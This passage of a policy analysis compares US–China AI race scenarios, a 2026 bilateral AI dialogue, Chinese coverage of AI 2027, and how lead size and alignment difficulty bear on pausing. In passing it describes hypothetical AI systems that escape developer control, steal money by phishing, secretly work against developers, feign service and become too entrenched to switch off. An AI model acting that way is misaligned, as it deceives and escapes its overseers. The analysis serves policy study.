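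The channel's usefulness depends heavily on the threshold for reporting an incident. If officials in Washington had to establish that an incident was an accident before they reported it, they would not use the channel during the first days, when the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency would have needed it most.

On 10 or 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He described the warning channel as something the governments were still setting up.

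Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

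Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he said the agreement covered the launch of any "major military operation", which is much narrower. That narrower version would stop an AI from starting a war but would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had ordered the attack. Neither version includes a way to check compliance, and the White House was slow to publish its own account of the meeting.

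As of 21 November, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

All this is much more limited than the inspections and capability ceilings in AI 2040. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the US–China relationship allows. He argues that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His view casts doubt on AI 2040, in which China signs a deal because it expects to lose.

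In AI 2027, China asks for restraint and America refuses, which the exchange in Shenzhen faintly resembles. But Xi made only a general call for safety, while his fictional counterpart offers "unprecedented concessions", and Washington agreed to talk while it was ahead. The record can't show whether China wants a deal only when it is behind, because by Epoch AI's measure it has been behind since 2023.

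### How AI 2027 reached Chinese readers

Chinese writers began discussing AI 2027 within a day of its publication in April 2025. The most prominently placed article, by the technology outlet New Intelligence Era, appeared on the messaging service WeChat and then on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. It summarised the story in a timeline that runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 consolidating power in December 2027. The summary left out everything about China, including the fictional Chinese company DeepCent, the stolen model and the race between the two countries.

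Others made similar cuts. A video with Chinese subtitles showed 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander and stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. A columnist on Tencent News left out DeepCent and the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up to AI in mid-2026, joking that China had woken ahead of schedule.

Smaller outlets wrote more openly. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, called AI 2027 science fiction and then retold it faithfully, including the theft and the threat to Taiwan. The post had 24 views after two weeks. The blogger Liu Wei described how the Chinese AI betrays its makers, but called China by a nickname, "East Big". His blog runs on a service that China often blocks, so he may live abroad.

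The liveliest debate was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread drew more than 155,000 views. Some users dismissed the forecast as half science fiction or an attempt to influence American policy. Others took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist, and some questioned the scenario's assumptions about alignment and chip controls.

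Outsiders cannot tell whether cautious writers, editors or officials made the cuts. The AI 2027 website, which depicts a coup against the Communist Party, was still open to readers in China without special software. One possible explanation is that Beijing did not yet treat AGI as a sensitive matter of national security. Another is that most of the posts had tiny audiences, and censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people. Either way, the evidence dates from the spring of 2025, more than a year before the two presidents started discussing AI.

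No Chinese-written scenario of the race has become well known abroad, but Chinese institutions do comment on American work. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a response to a RAND report, asks what "last strategic card" humanity must keep in reserve as the technology advances. The paper poses this question on behalf of humanity rather than China. However, a university commentary in English is written partly for foreigners and may be weak evidence of what officials in Beijing tell one another.

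## How the conclusions change when the assumptions change

The main scenarios, exercises and models lead to conflicting recommendations, from a government crash programme to a slowdown under international inspection. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in a few assumptions.

| Work | Theft | Lead | Escalation | Cooperation | Catastrophe feared | Policy drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
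| Situational Awareness | Likely, especially of methods | One to two years, with good security | First strikes tempting in a close race | America offers terms once it is winning | Chinese victory | National project |
| AI 2027 | Weights, once | Six months, then two | Cyberattacks and threats, no US–China war | Washington refuses until AIs strike a bargain | Takeover by misaligned AI | None, as it is a forecast |
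| AI 2040: Plan A | Methods public, weights guarded | America gives it up | Threats against data centres | Verified deal in 2029 | Loss of control, or one group in charge | Inspected chips, capability ceilings |
| Intelligence Rising | Frequent, often late | Can vanish in the last turn | Runner-up attacks in "quite a few" games | Rare, and somebody usually cheats | War or unsafe AI | Early deal protecting the loser |
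| RAND's Day After exercises | Some American players suggest it | Players can't tell | Players consider sabotage | Players want it against rogue AI | Players disagree | Better intelligence, plans, a back channel |
| MAIM | Security is lax | Small enough for rivals to react | Limited sabotage deters | Red lines first, inspections later | A rival's dominance, or loss of control | Threaten reckless projects |
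| RAND's prisoner's dilemma | Left out | None at the start | Left out | Possible if both fear racing enough | Shared harm from haste | Reliable verification |

Changing one assumption in a scenario can change the policy that follows from it. The US lead over China in AI 2027 is the easiest assumption to vary, because the AI Futures Project gives it in months.

### How long a lead a pause needs

A leader can pause for safety and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the time it loses by pausing. In AI 2027, the American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival before the theft and two months ahead after it. Suppose, as an invented example that is not in AI 2027, that the company stops its research for three months while the rival continues at the same pace. When it resumed work, the company would still be three months ahead if it had started with the six-month lead, but a month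 behind if it had started with the two-month lead. If the theft explains the whole drop from six months to two, then the theft alone would prevent the company from pausing for three months and staying ahead.

The result depends on how much of the lead the pause uses up and how fast the rival advances. A negative number in the table means the rival has taken the lead.

| What happens | Months left of a six-month lead | Months left of a two-month lead |
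|---|---|---|
| Leader stops for one month | 5 | 1 |
| Leader stops for three months | 3 | −1 |
| Leader stops for six months | 0 | −4 |
| Leader works at half speed for three months | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Leader stops for three months while sabotage slows the rival by 40% | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Leader stops for three months while the rival works twice as fast | 0 | −4 |
| Both stop for three months | 6 | 2 |

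A company with a two-month lead would therefore have time for a short stop or a partial slowdown. A partial slowdown suits Aschenbrenner's idea of moving much of the leader's compute to safety research. It would not help the committee in AI 2027 much, because the committee suspects that the model doing the research is working against its developers, and such a model would still be dangerous if the research ran at half speed.

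During a pause, sabotage that slowed the rival by 40%, the figure AI 2027 gives for early 2028, would save less than a week of the two-month lead, and China might retaliate. A rival that speeds up is a bigger problem, and theft can both speed up the rival and shorten the lead. Only an agreement would let the leader pause for any length of time without losing any of its lead.

How long a developer can pause without losing its lead depends on how far it is ahead of the nearest competitor that keeps working. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so if every American developer stopped for three months, the United States would still be four months ahead. If only one company stopped, another American company would probably overtake it much sooner than a Chinese one would.

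The US may also lose its lead only temporarily. In Arms race, one of CFG's five scenarios, an insider helps China steal several American models in early 2027, and by June China has caught up completely. It then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the practical know-how, though Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese companies already have the know-how. If CFG is right, an American government could secure its models, wait for the lead to return, and pause then. By then, though, the models would be more capable and possibly more dangerous, and officials would have to be willing to pause while the US was ahead.

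### If alignment is easy, or hard

The value of a pause depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, whoever builds superintelligence will control it, so a pause would achieve little. The main danger would be losing the race to a government or small group that would abuse its power. In that case, both Aschenbrenner's priorities and Chinese leaders' fear of an American victory make sense.

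If alignment is so hard that any hurried project will probably fail, racing is the main danger, and it hardly matters which country wins. The size of the lead matters most if alignment is difficult but developers could solve it in a year or two, because a careful leader with a two-year lead might then solve it, while one with a two-month lead would not.

CFG's scenario Diplomacy has two endings that show how much can depend on this. They share a history up to early 2029, in which an American AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, mostly by phishing. In the hopeful ending, researchers learn in October 2029 to detect deception in AI systems, and six months later they announce a reliable remedy for scheming. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty requiring companies to have a licence to build the most advanced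 systems.

In the other ending, developers switch to models that no longer reason in readable text, and safety research falls behind. In 2031, the American president allows a limited "controlled pilot" of a powerful new system, and China copies the move within days. Generals on both sides treat the pilots as a race. The treaty in the hopeful ending therefore depends heavily on a technical breakthrough. CFG could also have written an ending in which researchers solve alignment and the treaty still fails, so the two endings don't show that good safety research is enough for diplomacy to succeed.

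*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND paper in which both countries do best by sabotaging each other, gives some further support to the link between danger and cooperation. When the paper adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, it finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. As in RAND's prisoner's dilemma, the shared danger can restrain the governments only if they believe in it.

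Governments have to choose between pausing and racing before they know how hard alignment is. Pausing may give up a lead for nothing if alignment turns out to be easy, while racing may cause an irreversible catastrophe if it turns out to be hard. This favours caution for anyone who thinks losing control of AI is much worse than a Chinese victory. An official who considers the two about equally bad could reasonably choose to race if the evidence of misalignment was weak.

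### If rivals can see each other's projects

MAIM's threats and AI 2040's deal both work only if each government knows roughly what the other is building. Aschenbrenner's national project, by contrast, depends on hiding its methods from China.

Hiding a project is risky because a rival may discover it anyway. In *Arms race*, the American president starts a secret project that only 200 trusted people know about. China quickly finds out, merges its AI companies into a consortium with the government and stops publishing model weights.

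Visibility also limits what governments can agree on. In Diplomacy, the American and Chinese leaders let their companies keep developing more capable models in-house but bar their public release. They also ban open-source models above a certain amount of training compute. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model, but internal research is much harder to check. The agreement therefore makes it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI but lets the race between the two countries continue.

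It is less clear whether poor information makes an attack more likely. Critics of MAIM expect a government that can't see its rival's progress to strike early. In Multipolar world, one of the endings of Arms race, the two governments keep accusing each other of breaking a truce, but neither will escalate on intelligence it can't verify. Both reactions are plausible, because a government that expects to lose for good within weeks has much more reason to act on a suspicion than one that thinks it has years to check it.

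### If automated research is faster or slower

The AI Futures Project thinks the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If the gap between the two countries stretches or shrinks in the same proportion, a two-month lead becomes ten months at the slowest pace, and seven months would remain after a three-month pause. At the fastest pace, the lead becomes about 12 days, which might not be long enough to arrange a meeting between the two presidents.

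This assumes the pause lasts three months in both cases, which is reasonable if people have to examine the evidence and negotiate. If AI did most of the safety research, the pause could be shorter, but officials would then rely on systems like the one they suspected.

A difference in speed between the two countries also matters. If the Chinese developer in AI 2027 kept to its August speed, it would need five months to close the Americans' two-month lead, so the Americans could stop for three months after all without losing their lead. Officials therefore need to know how fast their rival is moving as well as how far behind it is, and speed is much harder to see from outside.

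Most of the scenarios treat faster progress as more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues the opposite in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND. She thinks accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Faster progress could calm governments if they mainly fear the unknown and then learn that AGI is less decisive than they thought. If they learn that it is decisive, they will have had less time to prepare.

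### RAND's eight outcomes

Some researchers have built sets of scenarios to compare assumptions. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight worlds that AGI might create. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

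The eight worlds differ in whether a single developer leads or several race closely, and in who gains power, if anyone does.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One developer leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

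The two worlds in which the United States gains depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, an assumption few of the other works examine. In the coalition scenario, AI favours neither, so America and its allies can spread AGI widely, and ordinary businesses use it to protect themselves. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, and the American government takes direct control of its development. The case for a national project is therefore stronger if AI favours attackers, even if China steals nothing.

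Two very different scenarios also feature a large American lead. In The New '90s, other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and are too weak to challenge the United States. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees the growing American lead as a threat to its government's survival and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor when American sanctions were hurting its economy. They add that China's beliefs about AGI could cause such a war even if AGI proved less powerful than expected.

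A longer lead gives the United States more time for safety but may also make China more desperate, which complicates the calculation about pauses. Pavel and colleagues call investment in American leadership a foundational strategy across several of the favourable scenarios. The same investment could also help bring about the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, so its appearance in the favourable ones isn't enough to recommend it. An adviser would also need to know why China accepts an American lead in one scenario and fights it in another.

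The labels depend partly on an American point of view. Cold War 2 ends in rough economic and military parity, which counts as a gain for China because America has lost its edge. The AI Futures Project treats a similar balance as one of the benefits of AI 2040. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins mainly by using AGI more widely and controlling the social disruption better, so the United States loses even with a lead in the best models. This scenario assumes that AGI will give rulers loyal and honest advice, but in The AGI Coup it doesn't.

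The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident that leads to an international treaty. Monitoring is patchy, and both America and China secretly continue their research, though the treaty slows them down. The main difference from AI 2040 is the quality of the inspections.

US–China competition may have helped to cause the disasters in The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup, but it no longer decides who holds power, and neither country can win. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap to build, export controls fail, and powerful models spread through publication, theft or independent development. Companies, criminals and political radicals all have systems as good as those of governments, so a few months' lead over China does little to protect the US. In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush out AI systems that cooperate with one another and become too important to switch off.

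Pavel and colleagues concede that their two main variables affect each other and that interviewing mostly AI experts may have led them to neglect other influences. They also group a treaty and a war together because either might stop AGI, although the two would require opposite policies.

### CFG's five scenarios

CFG arranges its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Either AI automates AI research and progress speeds up, or progress slows and AI remains useful mainly for particular tasks. Either one organisation dominates development, or it is spread among competitors. Each of the five scenarios splits into two endings.

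In the plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, and larger models bring smaller improvements. The United States and China remain hostile over trade, but talk of an AI arms race fades once defence analysts decide that AI won't give either country a decisive military advantage. In one ending, AI becomes an ordinary and widely available tool. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful published model, and a wave of attacks follows. The United States, China and the EU respond by passing matching laws against publishing the largest models.

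In **Big AI**, American companies dominate because they have the most compute, and by early 2027 Chinese companies are more than a year behind. Beijing invests heavily but doesn't start a full arms race, because AI is economically valuable but not yet decisive in war. The main conflict is between American companies and European governments. In one ending, a European company becomes a serious competitor. In the other, American companies suspend their services across the EU when it refuses to weaken its rules.

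**Diplomacy.** The escaped AI system frightens governments into working together, and the two endings depend largely on whether researchers can make such systems safe.

**Arms race.** After the theft, the United States and China attack each other's power supplies. In July 2028, China proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot reliably check compliance. In "Hot war", China invades Taiwan, and both countries strike each other's data centres. In "Multipolar world", a blockade brings them close to nuclear war before they agree to a truce. The EU helps monitor the truce and gradually becomes a third power.

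In the take-off scenario, AI systems increasingly run their own development, and the US and Chinese governments back their leading companies while postponing safety work. In one ending, the technology brings abundance and governments hand much of their work to machines. In the other, the systems turn out to have only pretended to serve people, and the US–China rivalry no longer matters.

Big AI and RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing both give the United States a clear lead, but China reacts calmly in one and drastically in the other. The main difference is whether Chinese leaders think AI will decide a war. Export controls that widen the American lead might help start a conflict if Chinese leaders believe this, but may cause little danger otherwise.

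Arms race closely resembles AI 2027, down to a Chinese intelligence service that waits for a better model because it expects only one chance to steal one. The resemblance is weak evidence that events would follow this course, because CFG exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team, and its 20 expert reviewers included two AI 2027 authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland. CFG at first assumed acute conflict, but feedback made it less certain that an arms race would end in war, and it then added Multipolar world.

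CFG considered estimating how likely each scenario was but decided against it. It also left out some futures because they were less useful for policy, including one in which companies publish powerful models and nobody badly misuses them. So although one of its ten endings is a war between the United States and China, CFG is not putting the chance of war at 10%.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

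Readers may still come away with a strong sense of what is likely, especially from a vivid story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

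Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although its event was only one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

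The theft in AI 2027 can have the same effect. An American committee's decision to keep using a suspicious model seems more believable once readers know that China has stolen an earlier one and is two months behind. But the combination of the theft, the short lead and the decision can't be more likely than the decision happening for any reason. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening, or about 35% if each step is 90% likely.

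These low numbers don't show that the story's ending is unlikely, because other events could lead to it too. For example, a committee might keep using a dangerous model because of competition from another American company, even if China stole nothing. To estimate how likely an AI takeover is, someone would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes to it, including many that nobody has written down.

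Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made fewer such mistakes when they counted cases instead of estimating percentages. A reader could imagine 100 possible versions of the next few years, count those in which China steals a leading model, and then count how many of those also have the American lead falling to two months. Counting this way makes it easy to see that the second number can't be larger than the first.

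The AI Futures Project says it writes in detail because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. The team says that writing out the whole picture draws attention to questions and connections it had missed, and sometimes shows that an event is more or less likely than it had thought. Specific predictions also let people check later who was right. The team planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which would give readers other detailed scenarios to compare with its own.

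Pavel and colleagues give another reason for describing strange futures, quoting the economist Thomas Schelling on "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A detailed story can make an unfamiliar danger easier to take seriously, but it may also make the danger seem more likely than it is. Officials who have never considered the theft of an AI model probably need such a story more than people who have spent years reading about it.

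The best evidence for the AI Futures Project's method is a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The team admits that the scenario got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted that models would reason step by step, that developers would use more compute to run them, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that governments would impose sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Only the last of these concerns relations between governments, so the record is better evidence that Kokotajlo can forecast technology than that he can predict whether Washington would refuse a Chinese offer to slow down.
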